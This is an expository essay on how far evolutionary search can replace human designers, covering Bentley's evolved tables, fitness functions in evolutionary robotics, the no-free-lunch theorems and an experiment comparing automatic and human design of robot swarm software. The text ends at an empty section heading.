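# How far evolutionary search can replace the human designer in engineering

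## How evolutionary design works and which decisions it needs

Evolutionary design uses evolutionary search to design engineered products such as furniture, heatsinks and the control software of robots. An evolutionary search repeatedly varies a set of candidate designs, scores them and keeps the better ones. Researchers call it digital evolution when it runs on a computer. The idea comes from biology but does not depend on living matter. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differences in fitness. A program that copies records in memory, alters the copies at random and deletes those that score poorly meets all three.

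Engineers in the early 1990s mostly used evolutionary search to improve designs they already had. For example, an engineer would choose a few dimensions of a turbine blade and use the search to look for their best values. Some researchers then began to claim that a search could start from random shapes and produce a finished design without human intervention. How far that claim holds depends on what people have to decide before the search starts and after it stops.

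### The loop

Before anything can evolve, somebody has to decide how to write a design down as data. This encoding, called the representation, can be a row of numbers, a string of bits or a piece of program code. It fixes the search space, which is the set of designs the search can reach. For example, if the representation consists of rectangular blocks, the search cannot produce a bentwood chair.

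The program then creates a population of, say, a hundred designs by filling in the data at random. Most are useless. The program decodes each design into the object it describes and scores it using a rule called the fitness function. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance the robot covers before it falls, an example that Lehman and colleagues use. Where the score depends on how an object behaves, a simulator usually has to work out the behaviour, because a search gets through thousands of candidates and building them all would be impractical.

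The program then selects parents from the population at random, with better odds for designs with higher scores. It makes new designs from them by crossover, which mixes the data of two parents, and mutation, which changes a few values at random. Neither operation uses any knowledge of tables or robots, so only the score guides the search. The new designs replace all the old ones or only the worst of them, and the program scores the population again. Each cycle is called a generation. The search ends after a fixed number of generations or once it finds an acceptable design, and a person has to set that number or define "acceptable" beforehand.

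### Bentley's table

In the 1990s Peter Bentley, a computer scientist then at the University of Huddersfield, wanted to evolve designs from scratch. Lehman and colleagues recount that professional designers told him this was impossible even for a table, which he then made his test case. The designers doubted that a search could find the right structure among so many possibilities, or that anyone could write a meaningful fitness function for a table.

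Bentley and Wakefield (1995), in *The Table*, describe the first version. Its only building block is a rectangular box with a variable width, height, depth and position. Six numbers define a box, so a design of five boxes takes thirty numbers. The program has no special part for a leg or a tabletop. Randomly placed boxes overlap, and the first two ways of handling this had drawbacks. Rejecting every design with an overlap discarded a large share of all offspring, and correcting the data of those designs often turned the offspring back into copies of their parents. Bentley and Wakefield chose to leave the data unchanged. Instead, when the program decodes a design for scoring, it squashes overlapping boxes until they only touch.

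They then wrote six scores. For the flat top, the program samples random points within the required area and measures how far the surface at each point is from the required height. For stability, it computes the centre of mass and checks whether this lies within the outer limits of the boxes that touch the floor. A stricter stability test places an object at the edge of the table and checks that the table doesn't tip. For low weight, there is a target mass, and a design loses fitness the further it is from the target. Another score covers overall size. The last one penalises designs that fall into separate pieces. It is needed because of the mass score, since the easiest way to lighten a table is to shrink the boxes, which can leave some of them hanging in the air.

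A search needs a single ranking, so somebody has to combine the scores. Bentley and Wakefield (1998), in *Generic Evolutionary Design*, give the rule for a later and more general version of the system. The program rescales each score *s* to make it comparable with the others, multiplies it by a weight *w* that the user chooses, and adds up the results:

F = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The weights set the exchange rate between, for instance, a flatter top and a lighter table.

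The first experiment of 1995 used five boxes, a population of 100, 300 generations and no edge-load test. It produced good but compromised tables. Some had excellent tops but weighed too much, and others had the right mass but a top on several levels. After Bentley and Wakefield added the edge-load test and allowed 500 generations, the search found two ways to keep a loaded table upright, a very low centre of mass and a very wide base. Nobody had programmed in either solution, so this part of the claim that the search invents is well supported.

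The remaining experiments show how much the results depended on the set-up. With three boxes, most of the tables were unstable. The researchers had expected a simple stack, but random starting positions rarely put three boxes on top of one another. With ten boxes, the search could not use them all, so the researchers removed the leftover ones by hand. Almost all of these tables stood on a single support. Four-legged tables appeared after the researchers had the program reflect each design in two planes, so that the search handled five boxes and symmetry supplied the other fifteen. Lehman and colleagues list the classic four-legged table among the designs that emerged from random starts, but they do not mention the role of symmetry in the 1995 work.

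Half of the professional designers' objection turned out to be wrong. The 1998 version uses nine numbers to describe each box, because a plane can now slice the box at an angle, and stores each number in sixteen bits. A five-box design is therefore a string of 720 bits, and there are more than 10^216 possible strings. A typical run scored about 80,000 designs (160 new ones in each of about 500 generations) and still produced a usable table. Bentley answered the other half of the objection, which concerned the fitness function, by writing one himself.

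One of the evolved tables was built, and Lehman and colleagues report that it has been in use for nearly two decades. Bentley (2009), writing for lay readers, adds that every run produces a different coffee table, so somebody has to choose one.

### Seven decisions

The work around the table breaks down into seven decisions, and the same seven recur in every kind of evolutionary design.

1. The problem. Somebody decides what the object is for and where the task ends. Bentley and Wakefield wanted a single free-standing object that holds things up at a given height.
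2. The representation. For the table this meant boxes, a rule for overlaps, a number of boxes and, later, symmetry.
3. The simulator, the model that stands in for the world during the search. The table needed only geometry and a centre of mass. For boat hulls and cars, the 1998 system fired particles at each shape and added up the forces of the collisions, as a rough substitute for the flow of water and air.
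4. The fitness function: which properties to score, what targets to set and how to weight them.
5. The settings of the search, such as the size of the population, the rate of mutation and the rule for stopping.
6. The choice of a final design from among the candidates and runs.
7. Acceptance for use. Somebody decides that the chosen design is good enough to build and rely on.

The search determines the size and position of every box, which is most of what people ordinarily mean by designing a table. It works within limits that people set through the representation, the simulator and the score. Of the seven decisions, it can make only the choice of a final design, and only if someone has agreed beforehand to accept whatever scores highest. The search can also take over part of the representation. In the 1998 version, a mutation that splits or deletes a box lets the number of boxes evolve,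 whereas in 1995 that number was fixed by hand for each experiment.

Bentley and Wakefield end their 1998 paper by claiming to have evolved designs "without any human intervention". The claim is accurate for what happens inside a run, but a person chose the scoring modules and their target values for each of the fifteen tasks, which included steps, heatsinks and optical prisms. The saloon car evolved around a fixed chassis, and one of the prisms began as a collection of simpler prisms from earlier runs. Bentley and Wakefield call the fifteen results acceptable "as judged by humans", so people made that judgment outside the search.

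### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic design

Swarm robotics, the study of groups of simple robots that cooperate without a central controller, has the most careful vocabulary for who intervenes in design and when. In manual design, a person writes the control software and refines it by trial and error. In semi-automatic design, a person runs an optimisation algorithm, inspects the result, and changes the settings or the score, repeating until satisfied. In automatic design, nobody intervenes once the task and its score are set. Birattari, Ligot and colleagues made these distinctions in a 2019 manifesto, *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*. IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Université libre de Bruxelles, repeats them in its summary of a 2020 paper in which Birattari, Ligot and Hasselmann argue that researchers should stop treating semi-automatic and automatic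 design as the same.

A Lego table from Brandeis University is an example of semi-automatic design. According to *Evolving three-dimensional Lego structures*, the experimenters wanted a table ten bricks tall that would hold 50 grams anywhere on its surface. They defined a score that rose in steps. A structure still short of the required height scored between 1 and 2 points, one that reached it and covered part of the surface scored between 2 and 3, and so on. The first attempt failed to cover the whole surface. *Problems defining the fitness function* attributes this partly to the score, since a design scoring 1.9 had almost the same chance of selection as one scoring 2.0. For the final run, the experimenters stretched the scores exponentially so that small gains counted for more.

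Birattari and colleagues would not count such a result as automatic. Under their rule, a method has to handle a whole class of tasks without modification. For any one task, nobody may tune the algorithm, adjust the simulator or add a term to the score after seeing the results. The method may reuse earlier solutions, as long as no person picks them for the task. Bentley's 1995 table also counts as semi-automatic because, although nobody intervened during a run, the researchers changed the number of boxes, added the edge-load test and imposed symmetry between runs.

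The manifesto illustrates automatic design with an imaginary gardener, Fiorella, who takes a robot swarm to three or four customers a day. Her computers design the robots' behaviour for the next garden while she drives there, and she has no time to check it. Birattari and colleagues say she would do better with manual or semi-automatic design if she had only one garden, because setting up an automatic method is worth the effort only over a long stream of tasks. The people who built her method still made decisions, but made them only once, for all the gardens.

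Birattari and colleagues complain that most articles describe only the final setting that worked. Readers often cannot tell how many attempts came before it, what the designer changed each time or which ideas they dropped. A count of human decisions based on published papers will therefore tend to be too low.

Evolutionary methods also differ in when the evolution stops. Off-line evolution ends before the design goes into use, as it did with the table. On-line evolution continues during use, as when robots keep changing their control software while they carry out the task. An inspector can examine an off-line design in its final form, but an on-line design may change after the inspection.

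Off-line evolution usually relies on a simulator, and the difference between the simulator and the real world is called the reality gap. Because of this gap, designs often perform worse on real hardware than in simulation, and roboticists have tried several remedies.

### What engineering judgement covers

Engineering judgement is the largely unwritten knowledge an engineer uses to frame a problem, rule out bad solutions and decide whether a design is acceptable. Once a question has been posed, such as whether a particular table will tip under a particular load, an engineer can calculate the answer. Judgement is needed to decide which loads to ask about, which simplifications are safe, and whether a numerically correct answer makes sense.

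Bentley's six scores leave out the strength of the joints, since two boxes that touch count as one object. They also leave out the cost of making the table and whether a sitter's knees fit under it. A carpenter would consider all three without a written specification. Bentley and Wakefield's twenty-box tables looked cluttered for a similar reason: the software scored only function, so it didn't penalize clutter.

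Lehman and colleagues suggest that experts omit some penalties because they find certain solutions so ridiculous or unexpected that they never think to penalize them. This is one way a design can score well but fail its purpose.

It also takes judgement to write a score that can guide a search, whether or not the score measures the right thing. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (2023), a review, describes two common problems. In the bootstrapping problem, the score fails to separate bad designs from slightly less bad ones, so the search has no direction. In deception, the score leads the search to an easy, mediocre solution, and the search stays there. The usual remedy is for someone who understands the task to build that knowledge into the score. The review acknowledges that the method's effectiveness then depends largely on that person's expertise, and it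 criticises manual design for the same dependence.

People can write some of this knowledge into the score. When a search returns an absurd design, those who look at it can often say what is wrong and add a rule against it, such as the penalty for tables in separate pieces. Lehman and colleagues count this as a benefit of bad results, because discussing them makes the problem more explicit. But this process deals with one mistake at a time, and someone who can recognise the mistake has to look at the design before it is used.

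## The argument for removing the designer, and the case against it

An evolutionary search depends heavily on the knowledge that people put into it, so it may seem odd to recommend leaving that knowledge out. In the 1990s a group of roboticists recommended exactly this. They worked in evolutionary robotics, which uses evolutionary search to design robot controllers (the software or circuits that turn sensor readings into motor commands) and sometimes robot bodies. The fullest statement of their case comes from Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, a paper from the University of Sussex. Nolfi and Floreano, who worked in Rome and Lausanne, made a similar case, as did Funes, in *Nouvelle AI*, part of a thesis from Brandeis University. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

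1. People design complicated systems by splitting them into parts that barely affect one another.
2. A robot's behaviour arises from its body, its controller and its surroundings together, and does not split cleanly into parts.
3. An evolutionary search needs only a score for the robot's behaviour. Nobody has to work out how to produce that behaviour.
4. People should therefore give the search as few of their own assumptions as possible.

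Husbands and colleagues say an advantage of evolution is that it "helps to throw away as many preconceptions as possible". Funes objects even to a person deciding that a robot should have a torso, limbs and a head. He wants the search to have full access to the building material and to determine how the problem is divided. Doncieux and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary robotics: what, why, and where to*, still describe the field as aiming to use as little prior knowledge as possible. According to Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics*, the approach can produce controllers or bodies "given only a specification of the task".

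The three premises are not enough to support the conclusion. They show at most that people are bad at designing such robots and that a search can run without instructions on method. The conclusion also requires that a search with fewer human assumptions find better designs than one with more.

### Clune's extension to machine learning

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) applies the same reasoning to machine learning. He contrasts two ways to build general AI, which he defines roughly as AI at least as smart as humans. In the "manual AI approach", researchers work out the components themselves. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm that would learn how to produce general AI. It would have to learn the learning system's architecture, the rules by which the system learns, and the environments in which it trains.

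This proposal is bolder than the one from the 1990s because an algorithm that generates its own training environments also sets its own tasks. Husbands and colleagues left the choice of task to people. Clune requires the environments to be "effective", however, and somebody would still have to define what that means.

Clune's main evidence is that Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, produced human intelligence. That shows such a process can succeed, but evolution had a whole planet and billions of years. He argues that either approach could reach general AI first and that both deserve study, and he discusses safety and ethical concerns specific to his own.

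### Whether people can only design by parts

Husbands and colleagues grant that people are very good at designing complex systems when they can divide them into almost insulated subsystems. Design gets harder when the parts affect each other. Ten parts form 45 pairs, which a team could check one by one. But if the effect of one part depends on what several others are doing, the team also has to consider larger groups, and ten parts form 1,013 groups of two or more. An eleventh part roughly doubles that number. Husbands and colleagues call the design problem intractable once interactions multiply in this way, and they see no evidence that people can solve it by traditional analysis.

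Funes, citing Harvey, attributes this to a limit of human cognition. Doncieux and colleagues describe it more as a matter of practice, saying that engineers often "fight" the interdependencies to keep the design process modular. Engineers have good reasons to do this, since a team can test a module separately, trace a fault to it and replace it. The fact that they usually design in modules is therefore weak evidence that they can't design any other way.

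Doncieux and colleagues also describe a gripper from Cornell University that counts against the premise. A robotic hand with twenty degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) is difficult to control when grasping. The Cornell gripper replaces the fingers with a vacuum pump and an elastic membrane full of granular material. It has only one degree of freedom and is easy to control. Its human designers simplified the controller by changing the body, which is the kind of solution that people who argue for removing the designer expect from evolution and not from engineers.

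Evolutionary roboticists divide their problems too. *Evolutionary Robotics* (Meyer, Husbands and Harvey, 2008), a survey of work from the 1990s, describes a robot that had to push a box towards a light. The experimenters evolved one program for pushing the box, another for moving along its side and a third for switching between them. In another experiment, a robot had to clear small objects out of an arena. Nolfi got the best results with a controller whose modules he had laid out in advance, leaving the search to determine when each took over. People may well be worse at designing tightly coupled systems than modular ones, but these cases show that they can sometimes design such systems, and that evolution often benefits when people divide the problem.

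### How far behaviour resists division

What a robot senses depends on its surroundings and on its own previous actions. Nolfi and Floreano point out that this makes it hard for an engineer to predict a robot's behaviour from its controller's rules, or to work out which rules would produce a desired behaviour. An evolutionary search avoids the need to work out the rules in advance by trying out complete controllers and scoring what the robot does.

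The main experiment in *Artificial Evolution* supports this. A cylindrical robot, hung from a movable frame in a dark arena, had to approach a white paper triangle and ignore a white rectangle of the same width and height. Its controller was a neural network, a set of simple connected units. The network's only visual input was the average brightness of three circular patches of the camera image, and four touch sensors signalled collisions. The search set the position and size of the patches as well as the wiring of the network.

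The best controller used two of the three patches. The robot turned on the spot while both gave the same reading and drove straight ahead when they differed. Because of where the patches were, this simple rule made the robot fixate on the sloping edge of the triangle and drive towards it. The behaviour depends on the patches, the network and the robot's own movement, and no component recognises triangles. Separate teams for vision and control would probably not have thought of this design.

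However, the parts of some machines depend on each other more strongly than those of others. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, note that most industrial robots perform precisely defined tasks that engineers can describe with a mathematical model. Better sensors can also make the parts easier to separate. A robot with a 3D scanner measures the distance to an obstacle directly, while one with an ordinary camera needs more complex processing to work it out.

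Husbands and colleagues based their case partly on the hardware of the time. They expected robot controllers to have relatively few components, like the nervous systems of insects, and concluded that these would have to interact in complicated ways. Trianni (2014), in *Evolutionary Robotics: Model or Design?*, reports that better robots, more informative sensors and more advanced control techniques have since eroded evolution's early advantage, at least for single robots. The premise is therefore true of some machines, and how many depends on the alternatives available to engineers.

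### Whether a score is enough

A search can run on a score alone. The argument for removing the designer rests on the assumption that people find it much easier to judge how well a robot has done a task than to specify how the robot should do it. Husbands and colleagues state this assumption and admit that opinion is divided on whether it holds for complex tasks. Nolfi and Floreano say that scoring the task itself works only for simple tasks. On a complex task, every robot in the first generation scores zero, which is the bootstrapping problem again.

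*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) raises a more general doubt. It proves that all search methods perform equally well when averaged across all possible problems. If a method beats random guessing on some problems, it must therefore do worse than random guessing, on average, on the rest.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three possible designs, X, Y and Z, and each scores either 0 (useless) or 1 (good). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to assign the scores, and each is a possible problem. A search tries one design, gets its score and then tries another. Search 1 always tries X and then Y. Search 2 starts with Z, then tries X if Z scored 0 and Y if Z scored 1.

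| Scores of X, Y, Z | Results of Search 1 | Results of Search 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both searches find a 1 within two tries in six of the eight problems. Search 2 succeeds on the second row, where Search 1 fails, and the reverse happens on the third row. Any other search that never repeats a design would also succeed in six. Two tries always leave one design untried, and that design could score 0 or 1, so each pair of results occurs in exactly two of the eight problems. Only the pair 0, 0 is a failure, so every such search fails in two problems and succeeds in six.

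The general theorem has the same form. Let *f* be a problem, *a* a search, *m* the number of different designs it has tried and *d* the list of scores it has obtained. For any two searches *a*₁ and *a*₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over all possible problems *f*. The theorem also covers searches that make random choices, as evolutionary searches do. It counts only different designs, so a search that scores the same design twice gets no credit for the repeat.

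### Where the match between search and problem comes from

The obvious reply is that nobody faces all possible problems equally often. In most problems the theorem covers, one design's score is no guide to the score of a similar design. Real engineering problems are usually more orderly. A stable table will probably still be stable with a top one millimetre wider.

Wolpert and Macready accept this. They agree that the problems a practitioner faces are never evenly distributed, and they extend the analysis to cover uneven distributions. If P(f) is the probability of facing problem *f*, the probability of obtaining the results *d* is

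P(d | m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, a) P(f)

A search therefore does well if it is good at the problems likely to come up. Suppose that in the example above, design Z always scores 1, which leaves four equally likely problems. Search 2 now succeeds on its first try every time, and Search 1 still fails on one problem in four. But Search 2 has this advantage only because it starts with Z, and whoever chose that starting point either knew something about Z or was lucky.

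Wolpert and Macready draw the same conclusion for real problems. Knowing only that a problem has structure gives no reason to prefer one search over another. Somebody has to know what the structure is and choose a search that suits it. They also show that all searches are again equal when averaged over all the ways in which problems could be distributed. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* says the theorems highlight the need for problem-specific knowledge to do better than random search.

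Husbands and colleagues used knowledge of this kind themselves. They chose to evolve neural networks instead of ordinary programs partly because the search space of networks is generally smoother, so small changes to a design tend to have small effects. They also thought networks would keep human preconceptions out. But preferring smooth search spaces is itself making an assumption, although a sensible one, about the problem.

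Advocates of evolutionary search can still defend a weaker version of their argument. The theorem sets no minimum on how much people need to know, and the knowledge may be very general. If smoothness is enough for most engineering problems, people could choose a smooth representation once and leave the rest to the search. On Clune's proposal, the algorithm could even learn a suitable representation from earlier tasks, provided they resembled the later ones. Only experiments that vary the human-built search space can show how well such general assumptions work.

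### The work that moves into the fitness function

People also put knowledge into the fitness function, which scores each design. So a common objection is that designers who leave the robot to evolution have to design a fitness function instead, which may take just as much understanding of the task.

Nelson and colleagues surveyed experiments with real robots and sorted fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer has to know about the solution beforehand.

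| Class of fitness function | Prior knowledge | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Reproducing correct outputs from a set of examples |
| Behavioural | High | Acting in a particular way, such as turning when the front sensors detect something close |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | A simple ability at first, then harder ones |
| Tailored | Moderate | Progress on the task, usually along with some desired behaviour |
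| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Success in surroundings that become more difficult |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Success against other evolving robots |
| Aggregate | Very low | Completing the task by any means |

For a robot that has to find a light, a score that only checks whether it reaches the light is aggregate. If the designer adds points for facing the light, the score becomes tailored because it includes an assumption about how to get there. In a building with many walls, heading for the light may be the wrong strategy.

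Behavioural and tailored functions form by far the largest group in the survey. Nelson and colleagues report that designers develop them by trial and error, using their own expertise. They also observe that many experiments on simple tasks, such as avoiding objects, use complicated functions that push the search towards a solution the designer already has in mind.

Floreano, in *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics*, gives an example. He and his colleagues wanted Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across, to drive round a narrow corridor without hitting the walls. They used this score:

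Φ = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i)

Here *V* is the average speed of the wheels, Δ*v* is the difference in speed between them, and *i* is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three run from 0 to 1. The score is high when the robot drives fast, goes straight and keeps away from walls. If the designers had left out the speed term, a robot could have got the maximum score by standing still in the open. Without the term for driving straight, it could have spun on the spot, and without the sensor term it would have driven into a wall.

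Anyone who can write this formula already has a good idea of what the robot should do. The search still added some useful details. The best robots drove with their better-equipped side in front and stayed below top speed because their sensors refreshed too slowly for them to go faster.

Floreano then tried to simplify the score by making the environment richer. He removed the term for driving straight and gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps. A black patch on the floor, under a tower of lamps, recharged the battery. The robot collected points for as long as it stayed alive, up to 150 steps. Neither the battery nor the patch was part of the score, but Meyer and colleagues report that robots evolved to return to the patch because living longer earned them more points. The designers had less to specify in the score, but they had built some of their knowledge into the arena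 and the robot instead, by placing the lamps above the charging area and giving the robot sensors for the floor, the light and the battery level.

The Sussex experiment with the triangle also involved more human guidance than a reader would expect from the argument. Husbands and colleagues started it with copies of one random controller, which they picked because its behaviour looked vaguely interesting. They first evolved robots to approach a wall covered in white paper, then a narrow white target and finally the triangle. Each stage had its own score, and each later stage began with robots from the one before. In the last stage, the robot earned extra points near the triangle and lost points near the rectangle.

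Husbands and colleagues say that evolution requires no assumptions about how a behaviour is achieved. Their experiment supports them in one sense, because the robot ended up using the sloping edge even though it was not part of the scoring. But they did decide what the robot should learn and in which order. Nelson and colleagues criticise this kind of staged scoring because it may restrict the search so much that the resulting behaviour is no longer truly new.

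Aggregate scores would avoid most of these assumptions, but researchers long dismissed such scores because of the bootstrapping problem. Nelson and colleagues suggest starting with a tailored score, then switching to an aggregate score combined with competition between robots once some robots can do the task, even if badly.

The survey contains some evidence in favour of using less prior knowledge. The most complex behaviours it covers consist of three or four coordinated simpler ones, and three of the four studies that Nelson and colleagues cite for these used fitness functions with relatively little prior knowledge. But four studies are too few to establish a trend, and the survey probably misses many failures, since they expect that most unsuccessful attempts were never published. Their classification also leaves out knowledge built into the choice of sensors, environment and starting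 conditions.

Trianni rejects the picture of evolution as black-box optimisation, in which a person supplies a score and a general-purpose search does the rest. He follows Doncieux and Mouret (2014), in *Beyond Black-Box Optimization*, who argue that the fitness function in most of these experiments is not purely a black box. In Trianni's view, the choices that experimenters make "shift the engineering problem from the robotic system to the evolutionary setup". He lists four things that they have to engineer:

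- the robot's body, sensors and motors
- the way the data encode a robot
- the fitness function and the search algorithm
- the range of situations in which the robot is tested during evolution

Trianni argues that success depends on the experimenter's ingenuity as long as there are no established methods for these choices. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey come close to agreeing, although two of them had also written the 1997 paper. They list the encoding, the controller's building blocks, fitness evaluation and the choice of algorithm as open problems, and say that much of the experimentation is trial and error.

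Even with this objection, setting up a search may still be easier than designing the robot by hand, as it probably was for the triangle task. But the objection does mean that people have to compare the two efforts to work out any saving. If they can use a set-up only once, that single design has to justify all the effort of making it.

### A stream of similar tasks

The 2019 manifesto for designing robot swarms makes a more limited claim on this basis. As the example of the gardener illustrated, Birattari and colleagues recommend automatic design for a long stream of tasks, and manual or semi-automatic design for a single one. The calculation behind this is simple. Let *C* be the cost of setting up the method, *h* the cost of designing for one task by hand and *r* the cost of one automatic run. If *h* is greater than *r*, the method pays for itself once the number of tasks *n* satisfies

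n > C / (h − r)

If setting up an automatic method takes 100 working days, and each design then takes one day instead of five by hand, the method starts to save time with the 26th task. It may also be worth using where hand design is unfeasible, as it is for the gardener between customers.

The tasks also have to be similar enough for one method to handle them all, but different enough to be worth a separate design each time. If every garden were the same, the gardener could use one hand-made program for all of them. Birattari and colleagues define a class of missions as a set of missions and the probability of each. Nobody has to write these probabilities down, as long as the missions keep arriving. They form the same kind of distribution as P(f) in Wolpert and Macready's formula, so the manifesto offers an answer to the no-free-lunch problem. People fit the method to a class of tasks once,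 and every later task in the class benefits.

Birattari and colleagues support the economic part of this claim with their imaginary gardener and give no measured costs. Testing whether automatic methods can match people across several missions requires experiments that compare them with human designers, and Birattari and colleagues found few of these in the earlier literature. Almost all the studies they discuss concentrate on a single mission, the case in which they themselves would advise people to stay involved in the design. Researchers rarely applied the same method to another mission without adjusting it by hand.

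## Experiments that compare automatic design with human designers

IRIDIA, the Brussels laboratory behind the manifesto, had already run an experiment of this kind. In *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015) gave automatic methods and human designers the same five tasks and tested the resulting software on a swarm of twenty real robots. The researchers knew of no earlier controlled experiment comparing automatic and human design of robot swarms. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014) had presented the first half of the work at a conference a year earlier, in *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*.

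Robot swarms are difficult for people to design because the goal is for the whole group, while the designer can program only the individual robots. Nobody has a general method for deriving the individual programs from the group's goal, so designers usually work by trial and error.

### The robots and the tasks

The experiments used the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot. Its software could read eight proximity sensors, eight light sensors and three floor sensors that distinguish black, grey and white. It also received the distance and direction of other e-pucks within 70 centimetres. The software could set the speed of each wheel ten times a second. Every designer, human or automatic, had exactly these inputs and outputs.

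Five doctoral researchers with about two years' experience in swarm robotics each invented one task. The rules allowed 120 seconds per run in a walled, twelve-sided arena of 4.91 square metres. The arena could contain up to three black or white patches, up to five obstacles and a light outside the wall. Each researcher also had to define a score that a computer could calculate from the robots' positions.

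| Task | What the robots had to do | What the score measured |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Gather in a narrow white area closed on three sides | Robots inside the area, added up over the run |
| Network | Spread out without losing contact, which broke at 25 cm | Area covered by the largest connected group at the end |
| Coverage | Spread over the arena but stay off three black circles | Average distance from a point in the arena to the nearest robot outside the circles |
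| Surface and perimeter | Fill a white square and line the edge of a black circle | Average distance from points on the square and the edge to the nearest robot there |
| Aggregation | Gather on a black circle, using a light and a white circle as landmarks | Robots on the black circle, added up over the run |

To keep the researchers from favouring one method, the organisers didn't tell them which methods they would test. In their 2014 report, however, Francesca and colleagues say the researchers knew that one method assembled ready-made modules, but not which modules.

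### Four ways to design the software

EvoStick is a conventional evolutionary search. Its controller is a neural network that connects 24 inputs directly to the robot's two wheels and is defined by 50 numbers between −5 and 5. The search starts with 100 random networks and tests each in ten simulations. It keeps the best 20 unchanged and produces 80 new networks by adding a random amount to every number in copies of those 20. A budget of 200,000 simulations is enough for about 200 generations.

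Vanilla searches for a state machine, which is a set of behaviours with rules for switching between them. Researchers wrote its twelve modules by hand before anyone set the tasks. Six are behaviours: explore, stop, approach the light, move away from the light, approach other robots and move away from other robots. The other six are conditions for switching: black floor, grey floor, white floor, many robots nearby, few robots nearby and chance.

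In a small example with two states, the robot approaches its neighbours until it reaches a black floor, then stops. While stopped, it has a one-in-four chance at every step of setting off again, and it also sets off if it is on grey floor. Vanilla can use up to four states with up to four exits each, and it sets the modules' parameters as well as the connections.

Vanilla's optimiser, F-Race, draws a set of random state machines and tests them from one starting arrangement after another. It drops a state machine as soon as a statistical test shows that another is significantly better. F-Race never modifies the survivors, so it is not an evolutionary search.

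The other two methods relied on people. In free programming, the researchers wrote C++ code however they liked and could use the internet and their own earlier programs. In restricted design, they had to build a state machine from Vanilla's twelve modules, with the same limit of four states and four exits, so they did by hand what F-Race does in Vanilla. Each researcher solved one task by free programming and another by restricted design, and neither was the task they had invented.

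People had four hours per task. The automatic methods needed about two hours and twenty minutes for their 200,000 simulations, so Francesca and colleagues say the humans had a slight advantage in time. This is true of elapsed time, but the automatic methods ran on a cluster of 400 processor cores and so used more than 900 core-hours per task. In four hours, a person could watch only 120 complete runs at normal speed. People could speed up the display, though, and watching a run gave them more information than the score, which was all the automatic methods kept.

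Neither people nor programs could test anything on the real robots while designing. Afterwards the researchers loaded the software onto the e-pucks unchanged and ran it ten times for each task and method. They mixed the runs of different methods in random order so that weakening batteries would not disadvantage any one method. An overhead camera tracked the robots' positions, which were used to compute the score.

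### The ranking on real robots

The five scores use different units, so Francesca and colleagues compared the methods by rank. The restricted designers ranked first, statistically significantly ahead of Vanilla in second. Both did significantly better than EvoStick and free programming.

EvoStick's main problem was the reality gap. Its networks did much worse on the robots than in simulation on the shelter, aggregation, and surface and perimeter tasks. Four runs of the surface and perimeter task failed completely because no robot ended up on the square or on the edge of the circle. These poor results may not be due to EvoStick's simplicity. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* describes a 2021 comparison in which more sophisticated ways of evolving neural networks did about as badly on real robots as a simple network, unless somebody adapted them to the task.

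The poor result of free programming surprised the researchers, including the five who had done the programming, because they had expected people to do best when nothing limited their creativity. The free programs scored well in simulation but lost much of their performance on the robots. Francesca and colleagues say that nobody had previously observed this reality gap in manual design in a controlled study. Their finding applies to designers who cannot revise a program after seeing it run on a robot. Engineers can usually do so, and it would probably have helped the free programmers most, because their programs lost more performance on the robots than those of the restricted designers.

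### Why restriction may have helped

Francesca and colleagues explain the ranking by an idea from machine learning, the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose a learning program estimates a quantity whose true value is *g*. Its estimate *ĝ* depends on the data it happened to learn from. The average squared error then has two parts:

E[(ĝ − g)²] = (E[ĝ] − g)² + E[(ĝ − E[ĝ])²]

Here E is the average over all the data sets the program might have received. The first part is the square of the bias, which is how far off the estimates are on average. The second part is the variance, which measures how much the estimates change from one data set to the next.

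Suppose the true value is 10. A flexible program estimates 6 or 14 with equal probability. It has no bias, but its variance and average squared error are both 16. A more rigid program estimates 11 or 13 with equal probability. Its bias is 2 and its variance is 1, so its average squared error is 2² + 1 = 5, which is lower than the flexible program's despite the bias.

In robot design, the simulator takes the place of training data. A neural network can connect any sensor reading to any wheel speed, so it can fit details that exist only in the simulator. A state machine made of twelve fixed modules has fewer ways to do this. It may miss the best possible solution, but its performance should also drop less on a real robot. People can also fit their code too closely to the simulator they watch while writing it.

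The ranking agrees with this explanation, since both restricted methods beat both unrestricted ones. The network task fits less well, because EvoStick did better than Vanilla on the real robots and Vanilla had trouble with the reality gap. The experiment also did not measure variance directly. That would have required each method to produce many designs for the same task, but each produced one program per task, which the researchers ran ten times.

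The modules may also have helped because all of Vanilla's behaviours except stopping include obstacle avoidance, which the free programmers had to write themselves. The experiment can't separate the effect of this working code from the effect of the limits. Practice may also have improved the restricted designs, since every researcher did the free programming on the first day and the restricted design on the second, according to the 2014 report.

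### Chocolate

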